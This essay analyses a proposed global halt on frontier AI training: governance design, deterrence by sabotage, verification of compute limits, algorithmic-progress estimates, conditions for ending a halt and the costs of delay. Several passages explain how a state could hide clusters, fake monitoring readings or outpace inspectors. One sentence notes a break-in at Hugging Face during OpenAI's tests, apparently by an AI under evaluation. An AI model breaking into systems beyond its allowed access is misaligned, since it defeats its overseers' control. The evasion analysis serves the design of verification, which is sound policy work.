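If governments did want a binding agreement, they would have to choose between one central body and several smaller ones. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares how each has worked in trade, the environment and other fields. The paper is about AI governance in general, not a monopoly on AGI.

A single body can stop agreements from undermining each other. The 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost thirty years to correct this. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures that might conflict with its rules. One body is also cheaper to join, since poor countries and charities can't send experts to dozens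 of meetings.

The main drawback is that international agreement is slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38%, about an eighth of the earlier pace. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues expect the most trouble where a few states have much more at stake than others, or where companies know far more than governments, and both are true of AI. If compute needs fall threefold each year, as MIRI assumes, a training limit that took as long as Kyoto would be useless by the time it entered into force.

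Central bodies can also be brittle. Lobbyists need to influence only one institution, and a rule that protects it from political pressure may also stop it from adapting. A central body can discredit better proposals by failing publicly, or block them by surviving without achieving much. Several institutions are less likely to fail together, though powerful countries have the resources to lobby them all. Expiry dates and regular renegotiation would help a central body adapt, but Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a badly designed one could be worse than having many institutions.

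They also describe a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators left most legal obligations out of the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that a US president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States later left. The trade-off is especially difficult for a halt, which needs strict rules and must eventually cover every country that could build AGI. But the United States and China together have more than 80% of the world's AI compute. They could negotiate strict terms first, as the 19 trading countries did in 1947, and then use the supply of chips to bring in others. Guterres's framework would include everyone from the start, so it will probably either take too long to agree or have weak rules.

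### Deterrence instead of agreement

Rivals might restrain each other without a common authority. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that they already do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call this mutual restraint Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

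If a country seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate others, or that it might lose control of, its rivals would have strong reason to sabotage the project. They could start with spying, move on to covert attacks on the training software, then attack the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. Knowing this, no government would make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making deterrence more stable by stating clearly what would provoke each response, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them. This approach is attractive because it relies on governments' fear of each other's success and does not require them to trust each other.

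Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that nobody could miss. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a country must instead sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, based on guesses about what the rival is doing. A large training run might be a bid for dominance or ordinary product development. Spies might miss the decisive advance if it came from a better method rather than a bigger data centre. American intelligence had watched for signs of a Soviet bomb for years and was still surprised by the 1949 test.

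Better information about rivals would not necessarily make states safer. In the late 1940s several American generals, and even the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think one reason this didn't happen was that the US government knew so little about the Soviet programme. Credible news of Soviet progress could have led to war. The openness that MAIM needs could do the same.

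Sabotage also only delays a project, because a country can rebuild, restore its weights from a copy and move the work underground. If each side destroyed all of the other's data centres, the United States would lose far more compute than China, so China might be more willing to attack first. A data centre that trains a dangerous model may also serve banks and hospitals, so an attack on it could easily look like an act of war against a whole society.

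Deterrence therefore seems more useful as a reason to negotiate than as a replacement for an agreement. Before either country could sensibly threaten the other, they would have to agree roughly where the red lines were, which is also the first thing a treaty would have to settle. The halt treaty also ultimately permits an attack on a violator, but only after inspectors have had a chance to establish the facts.

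### Signs that agreement is near

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026. Another promise to keep AI under human control would reveal little. It would mean more if both governments published the same definition of a serious incident, and still more if one then used the channel to report an embarrassing incident before the other found out.

The best evidence that a state would accept a common authority would be a sacrifice its rival could see. The United States could offer to cap its companies' training runs if China did the same. China could declare its smuggled chips or restrict the release of its strongest open-weight models. In the 1946 negotiations over atomic energy, neither superpower would give up anything important first, and the order of concessions became one of the main disputes.

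American domestic politics will matter as much as international summits. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so support from senators who want tighter chip controls would be a much better sign that the United States might ratify one than an open letter from people who already favour a halt. An executive agreement would be quicker, but the next president could abandon it.

A serious AI accident could quickly make rival governments more willing to accept a common authority, but the effect might not last. Oppenheimer's group finished its plan for international control of atomic energy seven months after Hiroshima, and within a few more months the American government had stopped believing in it. After an AI disaster, governments would have a much better chance of acting before their willingness faded if they had already agreed on the first steps.

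## Could limits on AI training be verified and enforced?

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would each want proof that the others were complying. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists many things one party might want to check about another, including the size of a training run, the safety tests behind a model, and how people use it. Size is the usual starting point because it depends on chips, which inspectors can count.

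Some of the necessary checks are routine, while others exist only as prototypes. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese, American and British researchers, concludes that the methods vary in maturity and that it will take more research and testing to find arrangements both countries would accept.

### Why chips are the point of control

Chips are easier to track than data sets or training methods, because a chip can be in only one place and anyone can copy data or a method in minutes. Chips are also expensive, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so a large cluster needs its own power lines and cooling.

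Few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, probably only two or three plants can run the process used for most AI chips, and two or three firms dominate the market for the fast memory they need. AI chips are also easy to tell from phone chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. The main gap is China's own chip industry, which is small but growing. Foreign inspectors could monitor it only with the Chinese government's consent.

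### Finding the chips that already exist

A government could order owners to declare their clusters, and could check the declarations against the sales records of chipmakers and server companies. That would probably find most privately owned chips. A rival government would worry more about chips the state itself was hiding, and would have to rely partly on what it could see from outside the country.

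The table uses the methods that Scher and colleagues consider most useful to foreign inspectors. It also compares how long each cluster would take to reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Cluster (H100s) | Power for the chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | How foreigners might find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | 117 days | Satellites, power lines, news reports |
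| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | 3 years | Satellites, unusual power use |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | 32 years | Sales records, smuggling networks, informers |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | 320 years | The same, with more luck |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | 2,000 years | Mostly informers and sales records |

Intelligence agencies can probably already find clusters of 10,000 chips. They might have to visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody had converted one into a data centre. Enforcing a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would require little more than this today, whereas enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require finding 100 chips in an ordinary building. The lower limit leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous, but it is far harder to check.

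Smuggled chips make verification harder still, because the sales records lead to the wrong owner. If 1% of the roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025 were hidden in one place, those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under two days.

### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because inspectors can start at the factory. The halt treaty would have them do this, and would stop any AI chip production they could not monitor. No government tracks chips this way yet, but export controls have led to some commercial tracking. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Nvidia will require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove which chips they have and where they are. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, whereas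 OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s a year ago.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a trusted computer within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away from it. In March 2026 the American chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

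Such tracking should work better against smugglers than against governments. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips' security features would withstand a determined state, and an owner can refuse to install the tracking software. Still, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report from the American think tank IAPS, presents export controls as a chance to test methods that a later treaty could use.

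### Inspecting data centres

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can count its chips, seal its cabinets, install tamper-proof cameras and confirm that machines are switched off. Nuclear inspectors already do much the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also proposes checking the building's design for hidden space that could hold undeclared chips.

Getting inspectors into sensitive sites is the harder problem. Intelligence agencies and armed forces have large clusters and don't want foreigners near them. Scher and colleagues propose relying more on automated checks and less on visits at such sites. This compromise might make the treaty acceptable, but it would put the lightest inspections where a state could most easily hide a forbidden project.

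In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) studied the inspection rules of 33 arms-control treaties. They report that countries nearly always inspect each other directly under two-party treaties, while treaties with many members often use an international body, and that international bodies rely much more on remote monitoring. For AI, they recommend continuous monitoring, with visits when something looks wrong. They want unusual readings to trigger an inspection automatically, because nobody has demanded one when the suspect had a powerful protector. Under the halt treaty, by contrast, the United States and China could each veto a challenge inspection.

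Recruiting inspectors could also be difficult. The nuclear and chemical weapons agencies pay inspectors $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Most of the chips in a declared data centre would be doing permitted work, such as answering users' questions. Inspectors would have to distinguish this work from training without seeing customers' data or a company's model weights. The methods for doing so are the least developed part of verification.

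The simplest approach is to measure power use and network traffic, which differ between training and ordinary use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that an operator could probably fake these readings. It suggests giving inspectors temporary access to the code so they can record what approved work looks like on those machines. After that, inspectors would need only the readings, and would investigate if the pattern changed.

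Engineers could also connect the chips with slow cables. Training in 2025 required chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model did, so slow cables would hamper training but still allow finished models to run. But researchers are looking for ways to train across distant, poorly connected sites, and if they succeed, this method would stop working. This is one reason the halt treaty would ban that research.

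A more precise method is to rerun some of the work. The operator declares every job, a device on the network records what goes in and out, and inspectors repeat a random sample on a computer they trust. If they check only 1% of the jobs and the operator has lied about 300 of them, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one lie. This works only if the recording device sees all the traffic and cheating requires many false declarations. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo describes a pilot of such a system that it is building on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo makes verification equipment, so it has an interest in being optimistic about the method.

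Finally, the chips themselves could record or restrict what they do. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years of development to make this secure enough against a capable state. Until then, their treaty would rely on on-site inspectors.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

A secret data centre needs electricians, cooling engineers, suppliers and researchers, any of whom might report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblowers could expose a project even if it were spread over many small clusters, where satellites and power readings would be little use. Governments could start whistleblower programmes now. The halt treaty would cancel secrecy clauses in whistleblowers' contracts, forbid retaliation and offer them and their families asylum.

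Such promises are worth less to someone who can't leave the country. Interviews have a similar weakness. Scher and colleagues would let American and Chinese officials question researchers, possibly with an official from the researcher's own government present to prevent misconduct. An engineer who knew about a secret state project would be very unlikely to mention it in front of that official. Interviews may be better at exposing a company that is hiding something from its own government.

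### What sixteen chips can do

The halt treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. Each chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision, a coarse number format that developers increasingly use for training. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If half of this capacity does useful work, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, 16 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second.

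At that speed they need about 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, above which the treaty requires approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, at which it forbids training altogether. With 16-bit numbers, the times double to about two weeks and four years. A small group could therefore cross the lower threshold secretly with little trouble, but crossing the upper one would take years.

### When the same ability needs less compute

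That protection wears off if developers find more efficient methods. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would take 10²² after about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3). Developers would no longer have to report the training run, and 16 chips could finish it in a week.

A group breaking the limits could also finish sooner by delaying its start. If the computing needed for training fell to a third each year, a group with 16 chips would do best to wait about nine months and then start with the better method. It would finish about 20 months from now, compared with 24 if it started immediately. If the computing needed fell to a tenth each year, it could finish in about 13 months.

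The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, based on models from 2012 to 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached the same number from the falling price of running open-weight models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. But several newer estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a common scale using their scores on 38 tests, and its main method gave a factor of six. Ho raised his best guess to ten in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50.

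Aaron Scher, who is listed first on the halt treaty, went further in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He measured how quickly the least compute any model had needed to reach each level of ability fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how he averaged the results. He expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200. The treaty's safety margins assume a factor of three.

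Other researchers think better algorithms alone achieve much less. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates a factor of about 1.6 if the data and the size of the model stay the same. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Ho says its results imply a factor of about 2.2 a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP, but this is extrapolated from experiments at most a hundred-thousandth that size.

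| Estimate | Yearly reduction factor | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP becomes 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 9.8 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| *The Price of Progress*, and Ho's 2024 paper | 3 | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2.0 |
| MIRI | 20 | 1.5 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The high ones include gains from better training data, some of which comes from stronger models. In one early case, a small model trained on a larger model's output retained 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. A halt would leave today's strongest models in use, so a developer who broke the rules could keep training on their output. But nobody could lawfully build stronger models to supply better data, and the gains that depend on ever larger training runs would also stop. The *International AI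 Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year, so losing those gains could make a real difference. The high estimates are probably the better guide to the first year or two of a halt, and too pessimistic after that.

### Why a halt would restrict research

Under every estimate in the table, a fixed limit on training would become ineffective within ten years, and under the three highest, within three. Lowering the limit each year would require finding smaller and smaller clusters, so the halt treaty is meant to slow the research that reduces the computing power needed for training. If a ban on that research cut the yearly reduction from a factor of ten to a factor of three, it would roughly double the time before the monitored band became useless.

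AI could make training limits harder to enforce by doing AI research itself. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Ho doubts that full automation would cause an extreme acceleration, because researchers often need large training runs to show that new methods work. He still sees roughly a 15% chance that training efficiency will improve a hundred-thousandfold within a single year. After such a gain, training that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²², and none of the proposed limits would have much effect.

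Scientists would be less free to choose their research and share their results. Restrictions on research into cheaper training and faster chips might extend to other approaches to AI, such as brain-inspired designs, if those began to look promising. Inspectors would treat an unfamiliar technique in a permitted training run as evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. A student who stumbled on a better training method would have to report it to a government office and tell nobody else.

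Governments would need an agency that knows the field well enough to distinguish improvements in medical models from improvements in general ones, and courts willing to punish people for publishing mathematics. They would also have many people to monitor. Interviewing the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies once a year would require 20 interviews every working day, or 280 if everyone who attends the main AI conferences were included.

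Inspectors could not count ideas the way they count chips. A ban on research would probably stop most open work, because most researchers want legal jobs and publications. It would be much less effective against a small state laboratory, which could also read everything published before the ban.

### When a state openly refuses

If verification shows that a state is breaking the rules, others have to make it stop. This is easiest when the state has no chip industry. Other countries could refuse to sell it chips and cut off its access to foreign data centres. Because chips typically stay in use for only a few years, the state would fall behind, and no one would need to use military force.

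That takes years, but a country that already has many chips can move much faster. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it expelled the inspectors and could use all those chips on one training run, it would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about six days. The halt treaty gives a suspected violator five days to explain itself. In practice, the chips are scattered over many sites, and developers spend months on experiments before a large run, so other countries would have more time to respond. Slow cables and remote off-switches could give them more. But they would still have only weeks or months, too little time for sanctions to work. The United States has far more chips and could move faster still.

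The remaining option is sabotage or attack. Scher and colleagues point to Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, reportedly an American and Israeli operation. They also cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China do, so a strike by either on the other's data centres could start a nuclear war. Each government knows that the other would hesitate for this reason.

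The treaty's promise not to retaliate wouldn't help much, because a state that has abandoned the treaty won't feel bound by it. Scher and colleagues answer that leaders who understood the danger would accept limited strikes, and that consolidating chips in known places makes them easier to disable. A government that thought superintelligence would kill everyone might take the risk, but it probably wouldn't be building superintelligence itself. The most likely target is therefore a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated and sees the strike as plain aggression.

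Poor verification makes war more likely, so keeping false alarms rare is as important to peace as catching cheats. If inspectors checked 1,000 data centres every day and each check had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, they would get one false alarm a day on average. Officials would learn to ignore the alarms, or would eventually act on a false one.

### A test that could settle it

Lucid Computing, an American start-up, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment and lets a government-funded team try to defeat it. According to Amodo, that team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. But tests on racks in a research cluster can't show whether inspectors would find a hidden building or outwit a foreign intelligence service.

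A convincing test of verification would have American and Chinese teams try to fool each other. Each government would secretly set up clusters of about 100 H100s on its own territory and try to disguise forbidden training in a declared data centre. The other side would look for both, using only the access the treaty allowed. To protect a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to find each hidden cluster within 117 days, before a run could finish. For a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the clusters could have 10,000 chips and the search could take up to three years.

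The pass mark should be strict. Inspectors who found all 29 of 29 hidden clusters could be 95% confident that their true detection rate was at least 90%. If they missed several, or accused many innocent sites, a treaty with that limit would not be ready. Borrowing chips for 29 clusters of 100 chips each would cost perhaps $90 million at 2025 prices, a small fraction of what either country spends on AI. Persuading the two rivals to reveal their methods of concealment to each other would be much harder, though they could start with disguised workloads in a shared laboratory.

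No exercise of this kind could show that a secret team wasn't inventing training methods that need less compute. The best available evidence would come from the training runs still permitted under a halt. If models trained with 10²³ FLOP kept improving as fast as before, the research ban would be failing. If they stopped improving, the ban would be working at least on open research, but governments would still have to rely on spies and informers to detect secret work.

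## How a global halt would end, and what delay would cost

Even a global halt that inspectors could verify could go wrong in two ways. The authority in charge might never allow AGI, even after researchers had learned to build it safely. Or the agreement might collapse suddenly, leaving countries with large stocks of chips and no rules for using them. The harm from a long halt also depends on what people lose while they wait.

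### How earlier treaties ended

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke of ETH Zurich, surveys major arms-control and environmental treaties for precedents, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement. None of them sets criteria for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose. Instead, they mostly regulate how a dissatisfied member may leave.

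The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences had no end date, but either superpower could leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and one five-year extension. Russia suspended its participation before the treaty expired.

If an AI treaty lapsed in this way, other countries would have less time to react than if a nuclear arms treaty did. Building many more warheads takes years, but a country that already had enough chips could finish a very large training run within days.

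### Conditions for lifting a halt

Finke assumes that governments would raise the limit on training compute in steps. He judges possible conditions for each increase by four criteria. *Accuracy* is how well a condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to game it. *Verifiability* is how easily all the parties can tell whether it holds. *Sovereignty* is how much freedom it leaves each government, and *precedent* is whether it has worked in earlier treaties. He gives accuracy the most weight, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

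| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No end date | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal on notice | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint AGI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety, including expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
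| Conditions to be agreed later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgement, and his text rates the precedent for having no end date as low, not medium. But they show the main difficulty, which is that progress in safety matters most and experts will disagree about whether there has been enough. Anyone can check whether an end date has passed, but AI may not be safe by then.

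Governments could appoint a council of experts to decide when to end a halt, and might ask it to estimate the chance that unrestricted development would kill everyone within 25 years. Finke expects some governments to reject the council's answer, because they would weigh unemployment against extinction differently or tolerate more risk. Narrower technical tests are easier to agree on but may miss the danger. Finke gives the example of a filter against misuse. Testers attacked it for about 3,000 hours and never got harmful answers to all ten test questions, but when anyone could try, several people succeeded within five days.

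Scher and colleagues want several conditions met before the halt ends: years of successful alignment research, expert agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous models, and a globally monitored project to carry on the work. Leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions depend on the actual danger more than a fixed end date would, but each addition gives a government another reason to refuse to end the halt. The United States or China could also keep the limits in place on its own by using its veto on the Executive Council.

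### How a halt could become permanent

Finke cites Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, for the view that nobody should ever build AI above certain levels of capability. A treaty based on this view would need no condition for lifting its limits. Its members could still end it by common consent, but under international law a country usually can't leave a treaty on its own if the treaty has no exit clause. A narrow exception covers fundamental changes that nobody foresaw, and Finke thinks it might apply if a country outside the treaty came close to building better AI than its members had.

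A halt could also become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares leaders who keep postponing AGI to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even leaders with consistent preferences might postpone it forever if the people in power were always healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Normally a competitor would end the delay by going ahead, but a worldwide authority has no competitors. Bostrom thinks a permanent halt is more likely if the halt results from a popular campaign that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful.

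### A five-year term and four months' notice

Finke's recommendation makes a permanent halt less likely. The halt would last five years, and at the start its members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for resuming development. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them in time, they could extend the halt by two years or end it.

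Finke bases this on the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. For AI he would reverse the order, imposing limits first and agreeing later on the conditions for lifting them. However, a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal and wait for the five years to run out. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen group of members might be enough, but the group would presumably have to include both the United States and China.

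Any member could also leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free to resume by the time the outsider's data centre was ready. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

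The calculation works only if the limit is high enough to require a large data centre. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and 1,000 H100s in an existing building could finish a run of that size in 12 days. The short notice is also risky when a member leaves for its own advantage, because its rivals would have only four months to respond. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, which is much safer for everyone else, but a government that feared being trapped might refuse to sign.

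### What builds up while development stops

Chip factories could keep working during a halt, because people would still want chips to run existing models. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how this would affect an agreement between two countries, one six months behind the other. At first, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level at which the leader stopped. If compute doubles every six months, then two years into the halt it would need less than six months. The leader would have less and less time to discover the cheating and respond, so it would have to spend more on monitoring.

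With the costs Gan assumes, the agreement stops being worthwhile for both countries after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts almost 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and the agreement would last longer if the supply of chips grew more slowly. But they raise a concern about *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Gan describes the plan, the two countries pause frontier development for the last five of those years, once AI has reached the level of top human experts.

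The same chips could cause a rush when the halt ended. At the growth rate Gan gives, the world's compute would increase about a thousandfold in five years. Companies that knew the end date could also prepare for it, which is one reason Finke gives a fixed term a low rating for accuracy.

However, a rush is not necessarily more dangerous. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of having a powerful system in use, which grows with every month, from the danger of each step to a stronger one. Suppose development would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. A year's pause at the start would lower that chance by almost five percentage points, even if nobody learned anything about safety, because developers would later spend less time at the most dangerous levels. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the chance.

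The benefit of an early pause depends on a step taken twice as fast being only twice as dangerous per month, so that its total danger stays the same. If haste makes the step riskier overall, for instance because nobody has time to test each model, the rush after the pause could do more harm than the pause prevented. Raising the compute limit gradually would reduce this danger. If the limit rose tenfold each year, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP would take three years, and inspectors could halt further increases along the way.

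### What waiting costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that superintelligence might cure most diseases and even reverse ageing, so he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if it succeeded. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching it now would increase their average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years to their lives, the threshold would be 33%.

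The answer changes if the launch can be delayed. In his model, 2.5% of people die each year before a launch. If safety research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers a 50% risk by five percentage points, which easily outweighs the deaths during that year. It lowers a 5% risk by only half a point, so more people die during the wait than it saves. At that rate of progress, waiting stops being worthwhile for people alive now once the risk has fallen to about 19%.

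Counting future people gives a very different result. The last column below adds nine future people to Bostrom's formula for each person alive now. They live equally long lives if the launch succeeds, never exist if it fails, and lose nothing if it is delayed.

| Risk of extinction if launched now | Best wait, counting only people alive now | Best wait, also counting nine future people for each |
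|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | About 10 years |
| 20% | 8 months | About 26 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | About 38 years |

Nine is a small number if humanity could survive for many thousands of years, and a larger number would lengthen the wait further. But the long waits depend on safety research removing a tenth of the risk every year for decades, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much such research lowers the risk. If it removed only 1% a year, launching immediately would be better under Bostrom's original model even at a 50% risk, because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

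A halt might also do less harm than the model suggests, because existing AI systems could stay in use and governments could exempt medical AI. Bostrom accepts that if medicine were about to slow ageing by 90% without AGI, it might make sense to wait 50 years. The AI Futures Project also expects very fast economic growth during its slowdown, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Anyone who expects superintelligence to arrive late, or new treatments to spread slowly, should also expect a delay to cause fewer deaths.

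### Whose interests count

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and treats people as if they cared mainly about their own well-being. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition Bostrom doesn't discuss.

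Readers commenting on a forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as a complete moral view, though it might be part of a better one. Another commenter defended the focus on existing people, noting that people spend far more on their living relatives than on distant descendants. That is fair evidence about ordinary priorities, but it doesn't show that people would accept extinction in return for longer lives.

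Consent is also complicated, because waiting would harm some people more than others. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. A healthy majority could vote for a 20-year halt that most of today's 80-year-olds would not survive. But a launch that went wrong would also kill children who had no vote.

### Whether to stop before AGI or after it

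Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is just after AGI exists and before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers could then test the actual system and use it in their work, so the risk might fall very quickly for several months and more slowly after that. He favours moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for months or a few years. If a halt came well before AGI, safety researchers would spend years with only weaker models to study.

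Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because they think a system capable of AI research may already be too dangerous to study. The break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests gives this view some support. A late pause also requires someone to recognise AGI promptly and stop while competitors are close behind. Bostrom himself says leading developers are now only a few months ahead, which leaves little time for a pause unless their rivals agree to stop too.

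The AI Futures Project's plan tries to get some of the benefits of both. Its agreement would be in force years before the final pause, and during that pause researchers could study AI as capable as top human experts. But AI that capable could also help someone cheat, so inspectors would have to monitor how people used it as well as what they trained. At the same time, the growing supply of chips would make a secret project faster.
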